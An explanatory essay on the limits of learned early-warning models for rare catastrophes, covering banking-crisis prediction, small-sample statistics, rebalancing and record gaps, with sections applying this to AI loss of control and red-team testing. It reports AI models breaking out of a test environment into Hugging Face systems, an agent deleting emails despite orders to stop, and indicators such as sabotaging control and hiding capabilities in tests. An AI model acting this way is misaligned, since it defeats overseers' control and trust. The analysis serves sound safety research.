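# Early warning of rare catastrophes from limited historical data: what learned models can and cannot detect

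## What an early-warning model is and why it needs past cases

An early-warning model is a statistical model that uses current measurements to predict whether a serious failure will occur within a stated time, either as a probability or as a yes-or-no alarm. Economists have built such models for banking and currency crises since the 1990s, and safety researchers have begun to propose similar indicators for artificial intelligence (AI). Most current models are learned, which means that an algorithm uses past cases to work out how the measurements relate to the danger. This works well when there are many past cases, but catastrophes are rare, and the worst AI failures that people worry about have never happened. We therefore can't assume that a learned model can warn of the next catastrophe.

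The earliest models were simple. According to *A systematic review of early warning systems in finance* (2023), the economists Kaminsky and Reinhart were the first to apply the "signals approach", using 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises between 1970 and 1995. This approach takes one measured quantity at a time and looks for a level beyond which crises tended to follow. At about the same time, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache used a regression that weighs several quantities together. Newer machine-learning methods, such as decision trees and neural networks, also detect when quantities matter in combination. For example, fast credit growth may be dangerous only when house prices are also high. All of these methods start from a list of past crises.

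### Building a model, step by step

One example is the banking-crisis model in *Learning from trees* (Gabriele, 2019), which uses quarterly data on 15 European Union countries for 1980 to 2015.

Building an early-warning model starts with a list of episodes. An episode is one occurrence of the failure together with the period leading up to it, and somebody has to decide what counts as one. Gabriele used a European database that treats a banking crisis as systemic when the banks show clear distress (for example, closures amounting to at least 20% of the banking system's assets) and the state intervenes. The next step is to choose the indicators, which are the measured quantities that go into the model. Gabriele chose 30, including credit, house prices, economic growth, interest rates and banks' foreign exposures.

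Labelling determines what the model will learn to recognise. Gabriele labelled every quarter from 20 to 4 quarters before a crisis as positive, meaning that it belongs to a build-up, when the conditions for a failure accumulate. Gabriele removed the crisis itself, the three quarters before it and the four after it, because indicators deteriorate just before and during a crisis, and a model trained on those quarters would become good at spotting a crisis that had already begun. All other quarters were labelled negative. Positives made up about a fifth of the remaining data.

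Next the algorithm fits the model to the labelled data. Gabriele's algorithm grows a decision tree. It tries every value of every indicator as a dividing line, keeps the one that best separates positives from negatives, and repeats the search inside each of the two groups. The share of positives in a final group serves as the probability of a build-up for any new quarter that falls into it. A tree that keeps splitting ends up with one quarter in each group, so it fits the past data perfectly but predicts new quarters poorly (statisticians call this overfitting). Gabriele therefore prunes the trees, averages the predictions of many of them, each grown with one country left out, and fits a final, readable tree to the averages. Logistic regression, the older standard, is less flexible. It computes a weighted sum *z* of the indicators and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z).

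Someone has to choose the probability threshold above which the model's output counts as an alarm. Because positives make up only a fifth of the data, Gabriele expects a sensible threshold to be below 50%.

The last step is to test the model out of sample, on episodes that were not used to build it. Some ways of doing this are harder tests than others. *Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015) compares two of them on a European dataset with 15 crises. Cross-validation randomly splits the quarters into training and test sets. This makes good use of a small sample, but a test quarter may come right before or after a training quarter from the same build-up, which makes the test too easy. A recursive test moves forward through history and lets the model use only the data from before each date, as a supervisor would have had to. Gabriele instead tests the model on whole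 countries left out of training. But more than half of the crisis quarters in that sample fall in 2008 or later, so a model tested on Spain, for example, has already learned from the same global crisis in other countries.

### What the scores mean

Suppose an invented country has 40 years of records, and a model gives or withholds an alarm each year.

| Years | What happened | Label | Years with an alarm |
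|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Calm | Negative | 4 |
| 10–12 | Build-up to a crisis in year 13 | Positive | 11, 12 |
| 13–14 | Crisis and aftermath | Left out | – |
| 15–24 | Calm | Negative | 18 |
| 25–27 | Build-up to a crisis in year 28 | Positive | None |
| 28–29 | Crisis and aftermath | Left out | – |
| 30–40 | Calm | Negative | 33 |

Two crises began in 40 years, so the base rate, the frequency of the failure before anyone looks at an indicator, is 5% a year. Recall is the share of real build-ups for which the model raises an alarm, here one out of two, or 50%. Many studies count periods instead of build-ups, which would make recall two years out of six, or 33%, so it helps to check which count a study uses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless periods with an alarm, here 3 years out of 30, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms followed by the failure, here two out of five, or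 40%. Lead time is the interval between the first correct alarm and the failure, here two years.

Is this a good model? That depends on what the mistakes cost. Holopainen and Sarlin express the policymaker's loss as

L(μ) = μ·T₁·P₁ + (1 − μ)·T₂·P₂

where T₁ is the share of build-up periods that the model misses, T₂ is the false-alarm rate, P₁ and P₂ are the proportions of positives and negatives in the data, and μ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on missing a crisis. They then compare the model's loss with the loss from having no model and either never or always sounding the alarm. In the invented country the model misses 4 build-up years and gives 3 false alarms. Never sounding the alarm would miss 6 years, and always sounding it would produce 30 false alarms. A little algebra shows that the model beats both only if a missed year is between 1.5 and 6.75 times as bad as a false alarm. Below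 that range the country does better to ignore the model, and above it a permanent state of alert is cheaper. For a true catastrophe the ratio could easily be far above 6.75.

A single impressive score can hide all this. *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) reports 100% recall for a model that uses the shape of market data to detect stress. The test set had 64 time windows, 10 of them positive, and the model's precision was 27.8%. It must therefore have raised 36 alarms, 26 of them during the 54 harmless windows, for a false-alarm rate of 48%. Raising alarms in more than half of the windows at random would be expected to catch more than half of the positives. The underlying signal ranked the windows much better than chance, so it does contain information, but nobody could have acted on the alarms individually.

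### Tasks that resemble early warning

Detecting a failure in progress is usually easier than predicting one, because the failure already has effects that can be measured, such as depositors pulling out their money or payments not arriving. But by then little time remains to prevent anything.

Predicting the exact date of a crisis is harder, and Gabriele explicitly rejects it as an aim. Crises usually start with a shock that nobody could foresee. A model may be able to recognise when a banking system is so vulnerable that a shock would cause a crisis. An alarm without a crisis is therefore not always an error, because the shock may not have come. Gabriele's list of episodes includes "near misses", periods when policy action or some outside event averted a possible crisis.

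Anomaly detection, as the term is commonly used, learns only what normal conditions look like and flags departures from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) calls training on a single class novelty detection, and uses "anomaly" only for tasks where the training data contain both classes. Training only on normal conditions requires no past failures, which makes it attractive where there are none. But many unusual conditions are harmless, and the build-up to a catastrophe can look like an unusually good year. Gabriele found low perceived risk in financial markets to be among the most important signs of a coming banking crisis. A detector that treats turbulence as abnormal would not flag years when perceived risk is low.

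### Many cases, few cases and none

A learning algorithm needs a large number of separate cases, and an event can be a tiny percentage of the data and still provide them. Learned warning works best on problems like card fraud, which Shyalika and colleagues class as "extremely rare", their category for events that make up less than 1% of the data. Banking crises are only "moderately rare" on the same scale. The dataset in *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) has 69 crises in 990 data points, or 7%. Fraud is still a much easier problem because it provides far more examples. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, ten million payments include 10,000 examples, and new ones arrive every day.

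In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) draw the same contrast across the work of financial authorities. They rate the data for fraud and compliance as ample and the consequences of a mistake as small, but for global systemic crises they rate the data as very rare or not available and the consequences as very severe. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2021) say the difference arises because day-to-day supervision deals with many similar events, while systemic crises are very few and mostly unique.

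Loss of control of an AI system is at the far end of this range. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as a state in which AI systems operate outside effective control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Candidate warning signs include sabotaging human control and hiding capabilities during a test, and the paper organises observable behaviour into 13 indicators. It also notes that existing studies do not establish which combination of behaviours would show that a system is approaching loss of control rather than failing in one particular test.

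Past cases cannot yet settle that question. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, draws on recorded incidents with deployed systems but does not count them as catastrophic loss-of-control events. The most striking incident so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the first known case of AI carrying out a real-world attack on its own. The incident was serious, but it did not put the models permanently beyond human control. Definitions also vary in how severe and how lasting the loss must be, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that early warning shots may be hard to identify. A modeller can therefore choose indicators for loss of control today but has no positive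 cases to label, and so cannot fit a model, count missed build-ups to set a threshold, or hold out an episode for testing.

### The argument against relying on past cases

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that we should expect this kind of learning to fail where people need it most. Their argument is about central banks and supervisors that might use AI to keep the financial system stable. Applied to catastrophes in general, it has five premises.

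1. Catastrophes are rare. A typical member of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43. A model has little to learn from, and a pattern in a handful of cases may be chance.
2. Their records are incomplete. Firms and agencies keep data in separate silos, and in 2008 nobody had an overview of the whole market for structured credit, the repackaged loans through which the crisis spread.
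3. Each catastrophe differs from the last in ways that matter. Banking crises share broad causes (heavy borrowing, a rush for liquid assets under stress, opacity), but the details are new each time, and supervisors generally find out which data they should have watched only afterwards.
4. The system reacts to its watchers. Banks change their behaviour when rules or supervisors change, so a regularity in old data tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. Economists know this as Goodhart's law.
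5. Mistakes are very costly. The direct cost of a severe crisis can run to several trillion dollars, while constant false alarms would choke off risk-taking that society wants.

The conclusion is that nobody can rely on a model trained on past cases to warn of the next one.

Rarity, gaps in the records, novelty and reaction all lower the accuracy we can expect from the model, while the harm from mistakes raises the accuracy we need. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) summarizes the problem as "When AI is needed the most, it knows the least". Much of the difficulty comes from how these factors combine. Fraudsters also react to being watched, but fraud models keep working because new cases keep arriving and the bank can retrain on them. Without new cases, the same reaction would be a much bigger problem.

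A model might still be right about the next crisis, but on this argument nobody has good grounds for counting on that beforehand. People would not necessarily do better without a model. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that human supervisors struggle with the same scarce data.

The market-stress model with perfect recall shows how a signal that worked before can fail on a new kind of event. In the COVID shock of 2020, with its threshold still set on data from 2003–2006, the model almost always ranked harmless periods above dangerous ones. It scored 0.009 on a scale where 1 means every dangerous period ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance.

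How strongly each of the five premises holds is disputed. *Answering the Queen* (2021), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, reports that a combination of 26 models predicted systemic crises in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom three years ahead, out of sample. Its summary adds that the method could not predict a crisis caused by a cyber attack, since no such crisis has occurred.

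## How little a handful of past events can establish

Data from four countries include few banking crises, so even a model that predicted all of them has been tested on only a few cases. However good the algorithm is, the number of past events limits what anyone can conclude, and that limit is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### When the failure has never happened

Take a failure that occurs with an unknown probability p in each trial. A trial might be a surgical operation, a year, or one deployment of an AI system. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

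(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So 300 independent deployments without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. If the rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 deployments. The true rate may be far lower.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of operations. Drug regulators use it too. The rule gives an upper bound, which is a poor estimate of the rate itself, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make a side effect nobody has seen look more frequent than it is.

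The bound is often disappointingly high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a standard example about contrast agents, which radiologists give patients before a scan. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate. About 2,000 patients would have to receive the new agent without a serious reaction to show by this rule that it is no worse.

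Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, its harm rate could still be 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would pass the same test 59% of the time. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, a test needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. These tests therefore work well for common harms and badly for rare ones, and a laboratory can calculate in advance which claims its test could support.

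Even then, the bound covers only the kind of prompt in the test. If real users ask for different things, a clean result puts no limit on harm in actual use unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. (The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers write.)

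For a catastrophe that would affect a whole country or the world, the natural trial is a year. Forty years without one are consistent with an annual probability as high as about 7%, and lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take 3,000 such years.

### When it has happened a few times

If a model raises an alarm before each of the five past episodes it is tested on, its measured recall is 100%, but the 95% lower bound on its true recall is only 55%. A model with true recall r catches all five with probability r^5, which equals 0.05 when r is about 0.55. A model that misses nearly half of all build-ups would therefore get a perfect score on this test about one time in twenty.

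*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact formulas for any mixture of successes and failures, known as Clopper–Pearson intervals. It uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the upper and lower ends and would reduce the lower bound here to 48%. Missing one of the five episodes would have a larger effect, reducing the one-sided lower bound from 55% to 34%.

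The equation for a perfect score is the equation for a clean record with r replacing 1 − p, so one table covers both.

| Independent cases, all favourable | Failure rate could be as high as | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 14 | 19% | 81% |
| 29 | 10% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A supervisor may want to know roughly how good the recall is, as well as how bad it could be. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n). Fixing a recall of around 80% to within ten percentage points therefore takes

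n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61 episodes.

At the OECD average of one systemic banking crisis every 43 years, it would take a single country about 2,600 years to have 61 crises.

False-alarm rates are much easier to measure than recall because the historical record has many more calm periods than catastrophes. A study can therefore report a precise false-alarm rate next to a very uncertain recall figure.

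### One crisis in many countries

Researchers compensate for the shortage of past crises by pooling data from many countries. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) uses data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, or about 2,500 country-years. At one crisis per country every 43 years, that would be nearly enough if each country's crisis counts as a separate case.

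Crises in different countries often aren't independent tests of a model. *Empirical facts characterizing banking crises* (2019), a study of 66 countries from 1800 to 2014, starts from earlier evidence that common shocks and financial links can produce crises in several countries at once. If one global crisis hits all 17 countries, the dataset gains 17 positive cases, but a model that recognises the build-up in one country will probably recognise it in the others, as in Gabriele's test on left-out countries.

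Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of recorded cases, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For a single crisis recorded in 17 countries, the effective number of cases is 17 if ρ is 0, about 6.5 if ρ is 0.1, 1.9 if ρ is 0.5, and 1 if ρ is 1. Adding more countries barely helps, because the effective number for one crisis cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the effective number for 200 countries would be just under 2.

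Dependence between events can weaken an impressive result. If the five successes in the earlier example were all part of one global crisis, and the model would have caught either all of them or none, they count as only one success, and the lower bound on recall falls from 55% to 5%.

Within one country, too, the number of quarters overstates the evidence, because neighbouring quarters of a build-up look alike. Under Gabriele's labelling, five crises produce about 80 positive quarters, but at ρ = 0.8 they provide only about as much information as six independent cases.

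AI tests have a similar problem, because testers often write many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. When an expert tries a hundred attacks and adapts each one to the last answer, the whole series counts as one trial.

Deployments of the same AI model aren't independent either if they share hidden flaws. With ρ = 0.1, 300 such deployments count as about ten independent ones. The formula is an approximation, and Kaur warns against simply putting the effective number into the equation for a clean record. A beta-binomial model is more careful and lets the failure rate vary between clusters. If the 300 deployments form a single cluster, this model raises the upper bound on the average failure rate from 1% to about 9%.

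### Patterns that arise by chance

A short list of episodes also makes it easy to mistake coincidences for warning signs. An indicator unrelated to crises has an even chance of being above its median before any one episode. The chance that it is above its median before all of eight independent episodes is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. Anyone who screens 500 such indicators should therefore expect about two (500/256) to have been high before every crisis. If the indicators are also unrelated to one another, there's an 86% chance of finding at least one.

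Adding more indicators without more past crises increases the number of chance matches. An analyst can turn each indicator into ten by adding growth rates, averages and time lags. That gives 5,000 candidates, of which about 20 will have a perfect record by luck. Another crisis would roughly halve that number, but it may be decades away, and a computer can undo the gain in a second by doubling the candidates.

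*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) demonstrates the effect with simulated data. With 60 observations, the strongest correlation between one variable and any of the unrelated variables was higher when there were 6,400 unrelated variables than when there were 800.

Considering combinations of indicators adds far more candidates, since there are over eight trillion ways to choose five indicators from 1,000. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) describes a fitted model whose output has a correlation of 0.92 with the observed outcomes. The best combination of irrelevant variables might have done just as well, so a high correlation proves little until it is compared with those that can arise by chance. The paper calculates how high such chance correlations can be.

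Holding some episodes back for a test has limited value. If an analyst screens the 500 indicators on six episodes, about eight will pass. Each of these has a one-in-four chance of also being high before the two remaining episodes, so about two useless indicators survive, the same number as if all eight episodes had been used for screening. The analyst could instead pick one indicator in advance and test only that, but a useless one would still pass a quarter of the time.

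### What rebalancing can and cannot do

Machine-learning researchers often treat rare failures as a problem of imbalance between positives and negatives. When positives are rare, an algorithm that minimises total errors can do well by never raising an alarm. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-scan dataset on which a decision tree was right about 97% of the time, while always predicting the majority class would have been right 97.68% of the time.

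Shyalika and colleagues list several standard remedies. Oversampling copies the positives until there are as many as there are negatives. Class weights, a form of cost-sensitive learning, make an error on a positive count for more during training. A third option is to invent new positives, and the best-known way of doing this is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. It picks a positive x_i and one of its nearest positive neighbours x_j, and places a new point at random on the line between them:

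x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ between 0 and 1

Suppose credit grew by 10% and house prices by 4% before one crisis, and by 20% and 12% before another. SMOTE could create an unobserved crisis halfway between them, with credit growth of 15% and house-price growth of 8%. Adding this point to the data means assuming that anything between two known build-ups is also a build-up, and the point can't represent a crisis that develops in some other way. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that SMOTE with default settings generates points very close to the originals as the number of positives grows.

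Copying the crises in the training data adds even less information, because ten copies of each have the same effect on training as giving each one ten times the weight. If an analyst copies eight crises into 80 rows and treats the rows as separate events, the usual formulas will understate the model's uncertainty by a factor of about three.

*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) shows that the errors in a logistic regression's coefficients shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of events, regardless of how many non-events there are. An analyst can therefore discard most of the non-events without losing accuracy, as long as those left still far outnumber the events. Duplicating the events can make the estimates less accurate. Wang's proofs assume that the number of events eventually becomes large, so they don't show how large the errors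 are with only eight events.

In Wang's analysis, rebalancing shifts only the model's constant term, and the weights on the indicators stay right on average. If the analyst keeps one negative in ten and fits the model as usual, the estimated odds of a crisis come out ten times too high. More build-ups then cross the alarm threshold, but so do more harmless periods. Lowering the threshold would have had the same effect without distorting the probabilities.

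Results from medicine are consistent with the theoretical case against rebalancing. In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues trained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without rebalancing. Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE did not systematically improve how well the models ranked patients by risk, and they generally made the predicted probabilities worse. In one task, predicting undiagnosed diabetes, oversampling left the ranking score at 0.83 but raised the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.027 to 0.162. Andersen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to extremely small datasets. A list of crises is that small, so the case against rebalancing it rests mainly on theory.

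Rebalancing sometimes helps. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average ranking score of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. But that benchmark did not include stronger algorithms, class weights, or a tuned threshold. In their own tests with two stronger algorithms, SMOTE did not improve the ranking, and a tuned threshold gave a better balance between missed positives and false alarms.

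Analysts can also accidentally inflate their test scores by creating synthetic positives before they split the data, because some points in the training set will then be near-copies of cases in the test set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications contain this mistake. They cite a review of research on premature birth that found more than 20 studies with near-perfect scores. Those scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data first.

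### What does help

Knowledge from outside the list of episodes can make up for some of the shortage. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues assume beforehand that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its reaction rate is below 0.75%. With that assumption, the same 167 patients without a reaction give an upper bound of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption, which is reasonable for a new drug of a familiar type. Without such knowledge, a supposedly neutral starting assumption is no substitute, because after only ten trials with no events, different "neutral" choices give upper bounds from almost zero to 24%.

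Knowing how a system works can help even more. *Data-driven prediction and prevention of extreme events* (Bialonski, Ansmann and Kantz, 2015) simulated a chain of 100 connected units that usually oscillate gently but occasionally produce a large pulse. Its method finds the moment in the record most similar to the present and predicts that what followed then will happen again. With only 13 pulses in the record, the method caught over 80% of new ones at short lead times, but the share fell to half at about 19 time units, less than a third of one ordinary oscillation.

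Thirteen events were enough because the system follows fixed laws without randomness, and the researchers knew which units were connected. Every ordinary moment in the record therefore helped to reveal how the system changes over time. Neither condition is guaranteed for banks or AI systems. To measure the recall, Bialonski and colleagues needed another 66 pulses, which they got by running the simulation for longer.

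When past episodes are few, a modeller can also estimate fewer coefficients. A common rule of thumb for regression is to have ten events per estimated coefficient. By that standard, a plain regression on Gabriele's 30 indicators would need 300 crises, and eight crises are too few for even one indicator. Choosing two or three indicators on theoretical grounds, before looking at the data, also avoids most of the patterns that arise by chance, but the model will miss any danger the theory left out.

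Pooling cases helps when the same indicators have the same relation to failure in each one. If the relation differs between cases, adding more gives a more precise estimate of an average that may describe none of them.

Large pretrained models can often learn a new task from a handful of examples because they have already learned general patterns from huge amounts of other data. These patterns are a form of prior knowledge, and they may well help with rare failures. Andersen and colleagues tested one pretrained model, TabPFN, on a task with 1,768 measurements. It scored 0.78 against 0.76 for logistic regression, but it had hundreds of positive examples to learn from.

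Even a model that can learn from few examples must be tested on enough episodes to show that it has learned. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on recall depends only on how many test episodes there were and how many the model caught. If it caught five out of five, the bound is 55%, regardless of the model's size. A pretrained language model's training data probably also include accounts of the banking crises in any historical test, so a fair test would have to use crises that happened after those data end.

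If a model has a good record on other kinds of rare failure, with enough cases to test it properly, that record would be evidence that it can detect the catastrophe in question, but only to the extent that the catastrophe resembles those failures.

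## Why the needed records are missing or unusable

The calculations so far have assumed a complete and correct record of every past episode. Real records have gaps, and the cause of a gap determines whether more effort could fill it and how the missing data distort what a model learns from the remaining data.

### Data that nobody collected or combined

Before the 2008 crisis, banks packaged risky American home loans into structured credit and divided it into slices, some of which would take losses before others. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, the banks kept the safest and the riskiest slices, for which their risk models were extremely poor. People recognised how much this mattered only after the crisis. A supervisor in 2005 could have asked for the figures, but would first have had to choose them from an almost unlimited number of things to measure.

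A modeller can now add structured credit as an indicator, but there will be no data on it for most earlier crises, because the market was tiny or did not exist. An indicator discovered through a crisis therefore often starts with that crisis as its only positive case.

Other data exist but are held separately. Most financial data never leave the firm that produces them. When a bank shares data, it may keep the copyright and allow their use for checking compliance but not for studying the stability of the whole system. Danielsson and Uthemann add that restrictions can even stop a central bank's supervisors from sharing data with its statisticians. This separation hides any danger that consists of many small exposures to the same thing. If 30 banks each lend 3% of their assets to one fund, each bank's file shows a minor loan, and only someone with all 30 files can see that the fund's failure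 would hit every bank at once.

Authorities have partly fixed this since 2008, for example by making firms report many of their derivatives trades, but such rules can't supply the data missing from earlier crises.

### Data that are inconsistent or change afterwards

Firms often record the same transaction differently, use different identification codes, and rely on old computer systems that make sharing slow and error-prone. Danielsson and Uthemann expect this problem to shrink quickly, partly because AI is good at matching untidy records.

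Revisions are harder to notice. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of economic growth within weeks and may keep correcting it for years. If a modeller downloads today's figures for 2007, the model learns from numbers that nobody had in 2007. It will then do better in a historical test than it could have done at the time, even if it is tested only on periods later than its training data. Modellers can avoid this by using the figures as they stood on each date, but only if somebody saved them.

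Experts also date crises in hindsight, and they may disagree. Under Gabriele's labelling rule, moving the start of a crisis by one year turns four of its roughly 16 positive quarters into negatives, and four quarters that the modeller had left out into positives. Hindsight can also make an indicator look better than it is. An expert who believes that credit booms cause crises may be more willing to call a banking problem a crisis if a boom came before it, and a model trained on those labels will then overstate how well booms predict crises.

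### Catastrophes that somebody prevented

Successful prevention also makes the record misleading, even when the data are complete and accurate. Suppose credit grew fast in 20 of 100 periods in various countries, and 10 of those 20 would have ended in a crisis without intervention. Supervisors knew that fast credit growth was dangerous, so they intervened in all 20 and prevented 8 of the 10 crises. The record therefore shows only 2 crises in the 20 periods of fast credit growth.

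| | Fast credit growth | Ordinary credit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Periods | 20 | 80 |
| Crises if nobody acts | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) |
| Crises prevented | 8 | 0 |
| Crises in the record | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

A model trained only on the last row learns that fast credit growth makes no difference. If the supervisors had prevented nine crises, the recorded rate would be 5%, and the model would treat fast credit growth as a sign of safety. The more reliably people act on a true warning sign, the less predictive it looks in the data. A supervisor who relied on this model and stopped intervening would face the original 50% risk.

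Better labels would solve the problem, but nobody knows what they should be. The record contains 18 periods in which credit grew fast and no crisis followed. Eight were real build-ups and ten were harmless, but nobody can tell them apart from the outcomes. The crisis rate is 10% if all 18 are labelled harmless and 100% if all are labelled prevented crises. An expert can try to sort them, as with the "near misses" in Gabriele's list, but the labels then depend on judgment, often that of officials with a reason to think their intervention worked. Similar periods in which nobody intervened would be better evidence, but there are none if supervisors always act on a sign.

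Prevention also changes which crises appear in the historical record. Danielsson and Uthemann consider it almost self-evident that the details of a crisis took supervisors by surprise, since they would otherwise have stopped it. The record therefore contains too few crises of the kind that people know how to recognise.

AI developers create the same gap when they prevent a failure. If a developer finds a model deceiving its testers and retrains it before release, the record contains an alarming test result followed by an uneventful deployment. A later analyst could conclude that the test was a poor predictor.

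### Catastrophes that left nobody to record them

We can study the Earth's past only because no catastrophe ended the line of descent that led to us. Our records therefore contain no catastrophe of that kind, however common such events really are. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes us underestimate dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The paper calls this gap in the record the anthropic shadow ("anthropic" because it depends on the existence of observers).

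The basic model looks at one past period. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe occurs in it, and Q the probability that humanity survives if it does. There are people around to look back in two cases: either nothing happened, with probability 1 − P, or the catastrophe happened and humanity survived, with probability PQ. The chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is therefore

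PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a catastrophe has probability P = 0.5 and humanity survives it with probability Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have the catastrophe, and 50 of those survive it. Adding the 500 worlds without the catastrophe makes 550 with observers, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, have a catastrophe on record. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times the 9% that survivors observe. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

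The paper reports a possible trace of this bias in the record of impact craters, where the very large craters are old. It says the bias affects estimates that rest mainly on the Earth's own past. A telescope survey that counts asteroids directly avoids it, because the asteroids would be there whether or not our ancestors had survived earlier impacts.

Thomas (2024) makes the main objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas accepts that survivors of a risky past will tend to find few catastrophes in it, but argues that their survival is evidence that the risk was low, and that the two effects cancel out.

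Suppose survivors look back on 11 periods and find one supervolcanic eruption, and they know that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption was 1/2 or 1/11 per period. If it was 1/2, survivors would on average see one eruption in 11 periods, so given that they survived, the record favours 1/2 by a factor of about 4. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is 39% if the chance of an eruption is 1/11 and 0.14% if it is 1/2, so their survival favours 1/11 by a factor of about 280. Together, the evidence favours 1/11, the frequency the survivors observed, by about 72 to 1.

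The general formula gives the same result. The probability of living through n periods with k eruptions, none of them fatal, is proportional to

P^k · (1 − P)^(n−k) · Q^k

The last factor does not contain P, so the value of P that best fits the record is k/n, regardless of how deadly eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues give the same expression in different symbols when they extend their model to a series of disasters. The two papers therefore use the same mathematics but differ on what survivors may infer.

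The main question is whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could never have observed the opposite. Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and could have seen it die. The Martian can treat the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A human knows the same facts about the Earth, so it is hard to see why the human should conclude anything different. Thomas admits that one step remains controversial, which is how learning who you are should affect your beliefs about chances when the number of people who ever live depends on those chances. Thomas's objection still seems right to me, because on ordinary principles of evidence what matters is the evidence people have and how probable each hypothesis makes it.

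The dispute has limited bearing on early warning because, even if long survival shows that fatal events are rare, the record contains no build-up to one from which a model could learn the warning signs. For AI, survival so far is also weak reassurance because the history is so short. By the calculation for clean records, five years without a catastrophe are consistent with an annual probability as high as 45%.

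### How AI incident databases fill up

Lesser AI failures leave survivors, and several organisations collect records of these failures. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors create a numbered record for each event, largely from news reports. In *AI Incident Roundup*, on the database's blog, Atherton (2026) describes the 148 records added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern faked or manipulated media in Kosovo, because election coverage there led Atherton to search back through the local press. Only 11 are in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

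The delay between an event and its record also varies. One of the 148 records is about a wrongful arrest in 2021. Another is about an AI agent that tried to delete a Meta safety researcher's emails in February 2026 despite orders to stop. That record was added to the database at least two months after the incident.

The OECD runs a larger monitor, which also works from news articles and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. A single record can cover one case or hundreds. When newspapers reported in August 2026 that researchers had counted more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping control or ignoring instructions in one month, the monitor listed the story as a single record, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A model that counted records would give all those cases together the same weight as the record of one student cheating in an exam with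 smart glasses.

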